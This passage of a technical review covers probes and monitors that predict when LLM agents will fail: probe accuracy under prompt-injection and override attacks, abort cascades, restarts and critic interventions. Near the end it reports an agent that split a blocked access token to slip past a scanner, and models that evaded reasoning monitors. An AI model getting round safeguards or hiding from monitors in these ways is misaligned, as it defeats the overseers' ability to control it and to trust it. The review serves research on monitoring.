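Such an estimate helps to decide which model should get a problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options (two models, plus a third at three levels of reasoning effort) and chose the option with the highest value of

p − λc

where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the option's usual cost and λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single option at about 70% lower cost.

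However, the linear probes got worse as the model reasoned longer. The table shows AUROCs for GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics, with a separate probe trained for each level of reasoning effort. Success means the most common of five answers was correct.

| Reasoning effort | Success rate | Linear probe | Small neural network | Word frequencies in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
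| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The neural network still reaches an AUROC of 0.76 at high effort, so Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information remains in the hidden state but a linear probe can no longer extract it. The evidence for this is thin. The AUROCs are averages over three test sets, one of which has only 30 problems, and the model failed just two of those at high effort. With so few failures, a random predictor's AUROC on that set would typically vary by about 0.2 around 0.5, which would move an equally weighted average by about 0.07. The network also did not recover the signal in a related test, predicting the share of correct answers to each problem, where the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40 for the linear probe and from 0.44 to 0.11 for the network.

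A simpler explanation is that longer reasoning makes the outcome depend more on what happens after the question, which no predictor that reads only the question can capture. Between low and high effort, AUROC fell by 0.10 for the predictor based on word frequencies, not much less than the 0.14 drop for the linear probe. On coding problems, where more effort hardly changed the success rate, the linear probe's AUROC hardly changed either (0.71, 0.67 and 0.69).

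Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained the probe each time and did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code. Their results therefore show a loss of readability, not a failure to transfer.

### Probes trained on ordinary errors

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, tested transfer with tool-using agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, workplace and Slack tasks. They trained probes on ordinary runs to predict whether the agent's next tool call would be wrong, meaning it would not match the benchmark's reference. They then applied the probes to new tasks, both in ordinary runs and under three kinds of attack.

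The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of a simple uncertainty measure, the average entropy of the tokens in the tool call. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

| Model | Signal | No attack | Prompt injection | Tool poisoning | System override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | Probe | 0.699 | 0.676 | 0.711 | 0.621 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | Entropy | 0.718 | 0.723 | 0.733 | 0.711 |
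| Qwen2.5-7B | Probe | 0.621 | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.575 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Entropy | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.799 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Probe | 0.695 | 0.702 | 0.731 | 0.431 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Entropy | 0.736 | 0.763 | 0.759 | 0.758 |

Prompt injection and tool poisoning did little harm to the probes, whose AUROC rose slightly in five of the six cases. System override lowered it for all three models, to below 0.5 for Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-14B under system override was the only setting in which the probe was significantly worse than entropy after correction for multiple comparisons. No attack changed entropy's AUROC by more than 0.03.

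The probes did worse than entropy even in ordinary runs, so poor transfer is only part of the problem. They had very little training data, because with 96 tasks divided into five groups, the probe for each step could learn from at most 77 ordinary runs, while each hidden state contains thousands of numbers. Bhandari and Lingthep also read only the last layer, whereas Silva and colleagues generally got their best results from the middle layers. The comparison also favours entropy because entropy is available only after the agent has written the call, while the probe reads the hidden state before that. This advantage is legitimate for an operator, though, since a monitor can still block a written call before the program executes it.

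*Latent Undertow* shows that small typing variations can also shift a probe's reading while the model's answer stays much the same. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, cites a finding by Lampinen and colleagues that the linear structure probes rely on can change dramatically over a conversation. If this holds for agents, a probe trained mostly on early steps could misread late ones, and averaging its accuracy over all steps would hide the problem.

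### What control tasks can show

A probe can also be accurate because of what it learned in training rather than what the model represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it, which they call a control task. Because the labels are random, the hidden states shouldn't encode them, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

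A linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the parts of speech and 71.2% of the random labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes, because the network does nearly as well on random labels. The same caution applies when a neural network beats a linear probe on an agent's hidden states, as in Arghal and colleagues' maze experiment.

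*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same random label, so memorising each word's label is the best strategy for the control task but not for the real one.

A probe trained on an agent could easily memorise the step number. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that could address this. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will succeed when patched (copied) into another computation. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The control shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any link between a label and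 its individual state. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Shuffling labels among agent steps with the same number would be a stricter test of *Goal-Drift Probes* than removing a straight-line trend.

But even a highly selective probe shows only that the hidden state contains the information. The later layers may ignore it.

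### Changing the hidden state along the probe's direction

To test whether the model uses what a probe reads, researchers can change the hidden state along the probe's direction, as described for the Django bug. If the model uses this information, pushing the state towards "the tests fail" should make the agent return to debugging instead of submitting its patch.

Suppose the model's next action depends on the hidden state h only through the weighted sum u·h, and the probe's direction is v, where u and v both have length 1. Adding αv to the hidden state changes the sum that the model uses by

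u·(h + αv) − u·h = α(u·v)

If the two directions are at right angles, u·v is zero and the push does nothing, however accurate the probe is. The probe could still predict the action because both sums tend to rise and fall together in ordinary runs.

Even if pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction changes its behaviour, the model may not normally use that direction. If the unit vectors for the probe's direction and the direction the model uses have a dot product of only 0.1, a push of length 40 along the first has the same effect as a push of length 4 along the second. Researchers should therefore compare the result with equally large pushes in random directions, and check that the behaviour changes in the expected way rather than just breaking down. A push with no effect is also inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information at other layers or positions.

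Among the studies discussed so far, Lu and colleagues report the clearest positive result, which concerns a model's persona in conversations. When Kaur and colleagues steered agents, accuracy rose by only about one point.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether an error signal could be used to correct errors in single answers to mathematics problems, not in agent runs. With Qwen2.5-3B, a linear probe on the finished reasoning predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. A probe on the first step reached 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that read only the text of that step.

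They tried four ways to use the signal. The most direct was to reduce the hidden state's component along the probe's direction ŵ while the model was writing:

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

With α = 1, this removes the component, and with α = 8 it reverses the component and makes it seven times as large. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and at α = 8 the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 6 points. Yuan and colleagues also used the probe to choose the best of 12 attempts at each problem. With the same model, this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. Asking the model to revise its answers lowered accuracy by 3 points, and having it revise only the wrong answers raised accuracy by just 1 point. They also blended hidden states from a correct attempt into a new one. A half-and-half blend made the smaller model's output incoherent,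 which reduced its accuracy from 65% to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". They compare the probe to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but not cure it.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Neither choosing among finished attempts nor asking for a revision changes any hidden state, so these experiments test whether the signal is useful, not whether it is causal. The blending experiment does change hidden states, but it changes every direction at once and inserts values computed from a different text, so the output could become incoherent even if the model uses the error direction.

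A more specific version of the experiment subtracted only the error direction. It left the smaller model's accuracy at 65% at one strength and 61% at another, but raised a 7-billion-parameter model's from 33% to 47%. The larger model's percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 problems, which would mean it went from five correct answers to seven. That sample would be far too small to show whether the direction is causal. Yuan and colleagues have shown that none of these simple interventions clearly helps.

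The probe had an AUROC of 0.95 across problems, but it was only slightly better than chance at choosing the best of several attempts at the same problem. Yuan and colleagues also found that in three of four models, wrong attempts scored 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations higher than correct attempts at the same problem. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65 to 0.69, so the probe seems to measure mostly the problem's difficulty. Changing an estimate of difficulty probably would not make the problem easier.

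### A web agent that invents page elements

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by identifying the internal computations that produce it. In their position paper, Aghzal and colleagues argue that its tools suit a single pass through a model with a fixed input, and that agents break the assumptions behind them. The tools assume that a few components and token positions are responsible for a behaviour, but an agent's decision may depend on many of them and build up over several steps. The tools also need two nearly identical inputs to compare, but each action changes what the agent sees next. The same internal computation can also succeed or fail depending on the state of a website.

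One example is a Qwen2.5-7B agent that worked on live websites. At each step, it had to choose from a list of available actions, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For instance, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax's site, the agent tried to type into a search box that did not exist instead of clicking the available "Shop" link.

Aghzal and colleagues first looked for the components responsible for the invented actions. They strengthened some of the model's attention heads and weakened some of its feed-forward blocks, the other main part of each layer. The best of many combinations made 8.9% of the invented actions valid and turned 2.4% of the valid actions into invented ones.

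Steering along a probe's direction worked much better. A linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted an invented action with an AUROC of 0.80, before the agent had written anything. Steering worked best slightly later, at layer 17, just as the agent began to specify the page element. It made 85.4% of the invented actions valid and 7.0% of the valid ones invalid. If every action were steered, these rates would reduce the share of invented actions from 32.6% to about 9.5%.

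This result counts partly against the position paper. Changing one layer at one token position corrected most of the errors, so researchers can locate the outcome of the decision in the hidden states, even though nobody has found a small set of components that computes it. But "valid" means only that the action was on the list, so the agent may have clicked a link that didn't help with its task.

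The point where a probe works best is also not necessarily the best point to intervene. When the agent began to write the element's name, the signal was strong from the first layer, but steering there corrected at most 46.3% of the errors. By then, the probe may be recognising a choice already visible in the text.

How well steering worked also depended on the prompt format. On the same tasks, the same steering corrected 85.4% of the invented actions when the action list was in JSON (a structured data format), but only 58.1% when it was a numbered list. The percentages are consistent with 35 of 41 cases and 18 of 31, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it's probably not just chance. The probe was also less accurate with the numbered list.

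To test whether two runs stay comparable, Aghzal and colleagues removed the agent's chosen action from the list and ran the agent again. The agent invented an action in only 38% of cases. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action only 28.1% of the time, and the two runs were often on different pages. Researchers therefore can't simply copy hidden states between the later steps of the two runs.

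However, researchers can still test causes at a single step with existing kinds of tools. Starting from the same context, they could change one part of it or one direction in the hidden state, then sample continuations with and without the change. Kaur and colleagues already sample continuations to label steps. The difference in success rates would measure the effect of the change, even if the runs diverged afterward.

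*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) reports a further experiment that gives the position paper better support. The experiment corrupted the model's internal representation of the action list at steps where the agent had made a valid choice. In about half of these steps, the choice did not change because the agent had used the same element earlier and could recover it from its history. The agent therefore draws on different sources for the same kind of decision at different steps, so an explanation that is correct at step 3 may be wrong at step 8.

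The web agent is still a poor test of the claim about long runs. Each task allowed at most ten interactions with a page, and the prompt included at most the last three steps, so a mistaken plan had little chance to develop. The failure is also visible in a single action, so a program could detect it by checking that action against the list. Goal drift, which the position paper gives as an example of a failure that develops over a run, may well be harder to explain, but this case does not show that.

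### A useful alarm may explain nothing

A probe can serve as an alarm if its score reliably correlates with failure. If 80% of runs with a high probe score go on to fail, an operator can have such runs checked without knowing what the probe reads. Similarly, a fever reading on a thermometer is a good reason to call a doctor, although cooling the thermometer would not help the patient.

A signal explains a failure only if it helped cause it, so that changing the signal would have changed how the run went. Suppose a probe for a web agent's current goal gives a low score shortly before the agent fails. The agent may have failed because it lost track of the goal, in which case repeating the instructions might help. But a confusing website could have caused both the low score and the failure, and then the agent would probably fail even with the goal restored. The probe would predict the failure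 equally well in both cases.

An alarm of this kind works only while the link between its signal and failure holds, so an operator has to test it again after changing the model, the tools or the prompt. These tests are needed even when there is evidence of a causal effect. The web agent's steering direction changed its actions, but it lost about a third of its effect when the list had a different format.

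## Setting an alarm and acting on it

To turn a score into an alarm, an operator must choose a threshold and decide what happens when a run's score crosses it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, which interrupt runs that would have succeeded, but increases misses, which let failing runs continue.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often the agent fails. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, set a monitor for coding agents to interrupt about 5% of successful runs. With Qwen3.6-27B, which fails about a third of the time, the monitor caught 30.5% of failures, and 76% of its alarms were correct. If the agent failed in 5% of runs and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct.

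### Errors from repeated checks

A monitor that checks a run many times has many chances to stop it by mistake. The share of good runs it stops depends on both the error rate of each check and how much the errors overlap. Suppose there are six checks, and each one alone would stop 2 of every 100 good runs. If all six would stop the same two runs, 98 survive, but if each would stop a different two, only 88 survive. If the errors are independent, about 88.6% survive (0.98⁶).

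One solution is to calibrate the threshold on whole runs. In *StopLoss*, the text monitor from an earlier section, Liang and colleagues check each run at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on. They take the highest score from each successful calibration run and set the threshold so that at most 5% of these scores exceed it.

This accounts for repeated checks, but only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the same threshold stopped 1.0% of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified and 27.8% on part of SWE-bench Pro, although the AUROC was almost the same (0.62 and 0.61). Most of the increase probably comes from higher scores on the new benchmark. Liang and colleagues suggest that runs on Pro are longer and so get more checks, but the median successful run had 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, a difference of one check.

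### The abort cascade

Ruan and colleagues calibrate each check separately and then limit how many successful runs the checks stop in total. Their "abort cascade" has a gate after each of the first six rounds, which stops the run if the probe's score is above that gate's threshold. They use "global recall" for the share of successful runs that pass every gate. (Wang and colleagues use "recall" for the share of failures caught.) The user chooses a target for global recall, such as 90%, and the algorithm proceeds as follows.

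1. Train a linear probe for each round to predict failure, and score every run with probes that have not seen its task.
2. Set aside 20% of the tasks for setting thresholds, 20% for choosing a cascade and 60% for the final test.
3. Give each gate a recall budget, the share of successful runs it must let through. The options are 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 and 1, which turns the gate off. Set the threshold as low as the budget allows.
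4. Try all 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations of budgets on the second group of tasks. Among those whose recall is at least 2 percentage points above the target, choose the one that saves the most tokens. If there are none, never stop a run.
5. If a formal guarantee is needed, test the chosen cascade once on a separate sample, and use it only if it passes.

The threshold in step 3 has to allow for luck in a small sample. If 57 of 60 successful runs pass a gate, the observed rate is 95%, but the true rate could be lower. Ruan and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson lower bound. If k of n runs pass, the bound is the pass rate q at which a result at least this good would have a probability of only 5%:

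∑ⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) · qʲ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

For 57 of 60, q is about 0.88, so this threshold would be acceptable with a budget of 0.85 but not with 0.90.

### How many successful runs a guarantee needs

Step 5 applies the same bound to the whole cascade. If all n successful runs in the sample survive, the equation reduces to qⁿ = 0.05, so

q = 0.05^(1/n)

With 59 successful runs, q is 0.9505, so even a cascade that never stops a run can be certified for at most about 95% recall. If a cascade stops one of the 59, the bound falls to 92%. Certifying 98% recall requires at least 149 successful runs, and 99% requires at least 299. An agent that succeeds one time in five would need about 1,500 attempts to produce 299 successes.

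The same limit applies to individual gates. Ruan and colleagues collected 800 runs for each main combination of environment and model, so about 160 are available for setting thresholds. A budget of 0.98 requires 149 successes among those runs, so budgets of 0.98 and 0.99 effectively turn the gate off unless the agent almost always succeeds. In practice, the search's options are 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and no gate.

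The certificate that Ruan and colleagues call exact assumes that the runs are independent. Their TextCraft data include eight runs of each task, and if the probe mostly detects task difficulty, it will tend to pass or stop all eight together. In the extreme case, 59 successful runs from eight tasks amount to eight observations, which can support a guarantee of only about 69%. Using one run per task would avoid this problem.

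The savings they report come from cascades chosen with the 2-point margin in step 4, which does not guarantee that recall will meet the target. They repeated the procedure with 20 random splits of the TextCraft data for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a 95% target, recall on the test tasks fell short in ten splits without the margin and in one with it. With a 90% target, it fell short in four splits even with the margin.

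### What the cascade saved

The table shows the share of generated tokens saved. The single gate is the best one the search could find.

| Environment | Agent | Single gate, 90% target | Cascade, 90% target | Cascade, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
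| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-2.5-7B | 11.4% | 19.7% | 10.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% |

The cascade's advantage is largest on WebShop, where the probes become accurate late. With Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's AUROC rose steeply between rounds 1 and 3 and later exceeded 0.92. With Llama, the probe was near chance for the first two rounds. Ruan and colleagues' explanation is that a single gate has to commit to one round, whereas a cascade can spread its budget over several. The size of the advantage with Qwen3-1.7B is still surprising, because the search could also have placed the single gate at round 3 or later.

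Ruan and colleagues compared the probe with a behaviour-based predictor, which became useful only around rounds 3 and 4, when many runs had already finished. With a 95% target, the predictor saved 24.8% of tokens on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, while the probe saved 42.2%. On WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, the predictor saved 9.9% and the probe saved 41.6%. Adding the behavioural features to the probe did not help. A baseline that reads the task description would be a fairer test.

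Ruan and colleagues used ALFWorld as a stress test and interpreted the low savings there as the method failing safely. But the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was reasonably accurate, with an AUROC of 0.764. The main problem seems to be that only 106 of the agent's 477 runs succeeded, which leaves about 21 successes for setting thresholds. Even a budget of 0.90 requires 29. Agents that usually fail, which would benefit most from early stopping, provide the fewest successes for calibrating it.

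### When stopping pays

Saved tokens are not a gain if too many successes are lost with them. Let g be the share of the agents' running costs that the monitor saves, m the monitor's own cost as a share of the same total, and r the share of successes it stops. Liang and colleagues show that the cost per successful run changes by a factor of

(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

This factor is below 1 only if g is greater than m + r. In Ruan and colleagues' best case, it is about 0.44 if monitoring adds no overhead. For Qwen3-1.7B on ALFWorld, the cascade saved 4.3% of tokens but lost 4.0% of successes, so it gained almost nothing.

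An accurate monitor can cost more than it saves. Liang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. The judge's AUROC of 0.747 was the highest in their study, and it avoided 16.0% of the running costs. But the judge itself cost 44.9% of what the full runs would have cost, and it stopped 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded, so the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%. On part of SWE-bench Pro, where the runs were more expensive, the same judge reduced the cost per solved task by 26.5%.

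The formula also leaves out the value of a solution. Running GPT-5.6 Luna to the end on 425 SWE-bench Verified tasks cost $28.44 and solved 306 of them. StopLoss saved about $1.55 and lost three solutions, which is roughly 50 cents saved per lost solution, as calculated from the reported figures. An operator with a fixed list of bugs would probably prefer the three repairs, but one whose budget can't cover every bug could spend the $1.55 on other tasks and solve about 17 of them, if they were equally easy.

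A probe also has the initial cost of collecting labeled runs. If collecting them costs as much as 800 ordinary runs and the monitor saves 20% of the cost of each later run, it pays for itself after 4,000 runs. Ruan and colleagues did not measure the delay or financial cost of their monitor.

### Restarting the run

An operator could use the saved tokens for another attempt. Ruan and colleagues did not test this, but Wang and colleagues did, with a monitor called FailFast. It is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads only the text of the bug report and the last eight steps. Its training labels include the final outcome and how many of the originally failing tests passed after each edit.

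FailFast was trained on runs by Qwen3.6-27B and applied to four agents, including the closed model Gemini 3 Flash. With thresholds set to stop about 5% of successful runs, it saved 14.6 to 20.4% of tokens. A rule that used only the number of steps saved 10.0 to 12.0%, so counting steps achieves more than half of the saving without reading the transcript.

They then compared two kinds of restart, using a monitor trained on each agent's own runs. A cold restart keeps nothing from the stopped run. The other kind also clears the context, but the agent can inspect the stopped run's edits and apply or ignore them. The table shows the share of tasks solved and, in brackets, the extra tokens used compared with one ordinary run.

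| Agent | Good runs stopped (target) | No monitor | Cold restart | Restart with saved edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10% | 48.2% | 50.8% (+12.1%) | 52.2% (+36.9%) |
| Gemma4-31B | 10% | 62.2% | 64.0% (+7.2%) | 65.2% (+20.5%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 10% | 66.6% | 67.2% (+17.8%) | 69.8% (+30.3%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 66.6% | 66.8% (+18.2%) | 71.8% (+43.8%) |

The last row shows why a cold restart achieves so little. Out of 100 runs, the monitor stops about 39, of which 23 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. A cold restart rescues 4.6 of the 23 but loses 4.4 of the 16. With the saved edits, the agent rescues 6.6 and loses only 1.4, so most of the advantage comes from losing fewer of the runs stopped by false alarms.

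Part of this is because, after the alarm, the method lets the run continue until the agent makes another edit and then goes five steps without one. When Wang and colleagues instead saved the edits at the moment of the alarm, the share of good runs lost rose from 8.8% to 18.8%. The results also don't show how much the monitor contributes, because a second attempt might benefit from the first one's finished patch even without an alarm. The test set had 100 tasks with five runs each, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

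### Interrupting the agent during a run

A monitor can also try to correct the agent without stopping the run. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found that this can do considerable harm even when the monitor predicts failure well. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model as a critic, which had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the context. The system could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 steps.

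The table gives success rates in percent. The ranges cover both kinds of intervention, with and without calibration of the critic's probabilities. GAIA is a benchmark of general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and other tools.

| Agent | HotpotQA, alone | HotpotQA, with critic | GAIA, alone | GAIA, with critic | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7–54.7 | 18.9 | 8.9–14.5 | 5.8 | 6.9–8.6 |
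| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7–70.3 | 34.4 | 23.3–31.1 | 14.7 | 13.4–15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7–38.5 | 46.7 | 12.2–16.7 | 16.1 | 15.3–16.6 |

On HotpotQA, all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. After one intervention, the agent often abandoned a correct answer and started an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions.

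Much of the damage seems to come from the interruption itself. Qwen-3-8B had a success rate of 57.0% on its own, 51.0% when the critic could undo its actions (54.0% with a higher threshold), and 49.0% when actions were undone at random as often as the critic did. The critic's AUROC may also overstate how much it could help. The held-out steps came from only 21 tasks, so the critic could have scored well by recognising hard tasks, without detecting whether the agent's last action was a mistake.

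Vasudev and colleagues describe the trade-off with three rates. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

Δ = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Intervention therefore helps only if p > d/(r + d). In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen-3-8B, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test of 202 tasks, the best version raised success by 2.8 percentage points.

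They recommend such a trial before any deployment. This is good advice, but the inequality adds little, since it holds exactly when success rises in the trial. The rates also partly reflect chance, because an agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time even without an interruption. The estimate of d seems to come from only about 16 successful runs.

Even a perfect critic would have limited value here. When Vasudev and colleagues counted only interventions in runs that would have failed, success on HotpotQA rose by 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running the agent twice and always choosing the better result would have raised it by 6.7 to 11.0 points. That also requires a perfect judge, but it cannot turn a success into a failure. Better advice does not necessarily help either. Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 give corrective feedback to coding agents. The feedback raised Qwen3.5-9B's success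 rate by 4.2 points but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2 points.

The best response to an alarm depends partly on how much harm a false alarm would do. Stopping a run that would have succeeded loses a success, while unnecessary thinking mostly wastes tokens. Of the responses described earlier, well-timed thinking added about 4.5 points on τ-Bench, and steering added about one point on ScienceWorld. Stopping runs to free computation was worthwhile in simulation only at a within-task AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93.

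Asking a person makes false alarms even less disruptive, provided there aren't too many. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The monitor reviews the whole trajectory because harmless-looking steps can add up to something the user would not allow. In one run, a scanner had blocked an access token, so the agent split the token into two pieces and reassembled it later. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of earlier incidents. The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. OpenAI does not give a false-alarm rate, but mentions tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

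### Reading hidden states in practice

A monitor that uses hidden states needs access to the model's weights, or a server that outputs the hidden states while the agent runs. A company that uses a closed model through an API normally has neither. According to Wang and colleagues, most such APIs don't even provide token probabilities. The company can still monitor the transcript or, as described earlier, run it through an open model and probe that model's hidden states.

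Developers can read their own models' hidden states, and some do. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work informed the probes Google uses to detect misuse in the public versions of Gemini. OpenAI added activation classifiers, which are probes of this kind, to GPT-5.6's safeguards to detect cyber abuse. In August 2026, it described a new multi-stage system for monitoring its own models, which uses activation classifiers in the first stage. These probes are meant to detect misuse or dangerous behaviour, and success at that doesn't show that a probe can recognise when an agent is about to submit a bad patch.

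Developers also monitor long runs by reading text. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI reviewed tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, each within 30 minutes after it finished. That is too late to stop a run, but OpenAI hopes to check actions before they happen. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic similarly uses Claude Opus 4.6 to read the output of internal agents afterward.

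Text monitors may become less reliable. OpenAI found that models of its GPT-6 Astra class could evade monitors of their written reasoning when tests instructed them to avoid detection. Probes that read hidden states might help in such cases, but Kramár and colleagues found that existing types generalised poorly from short contexts to long ones. New probe architectures handled the longer contexts, but the probes also needed varied training data to work across other changes, such as conversations with many turns. Combining probes with a language model prompted to classify the text gave the best accuracy with little computation.
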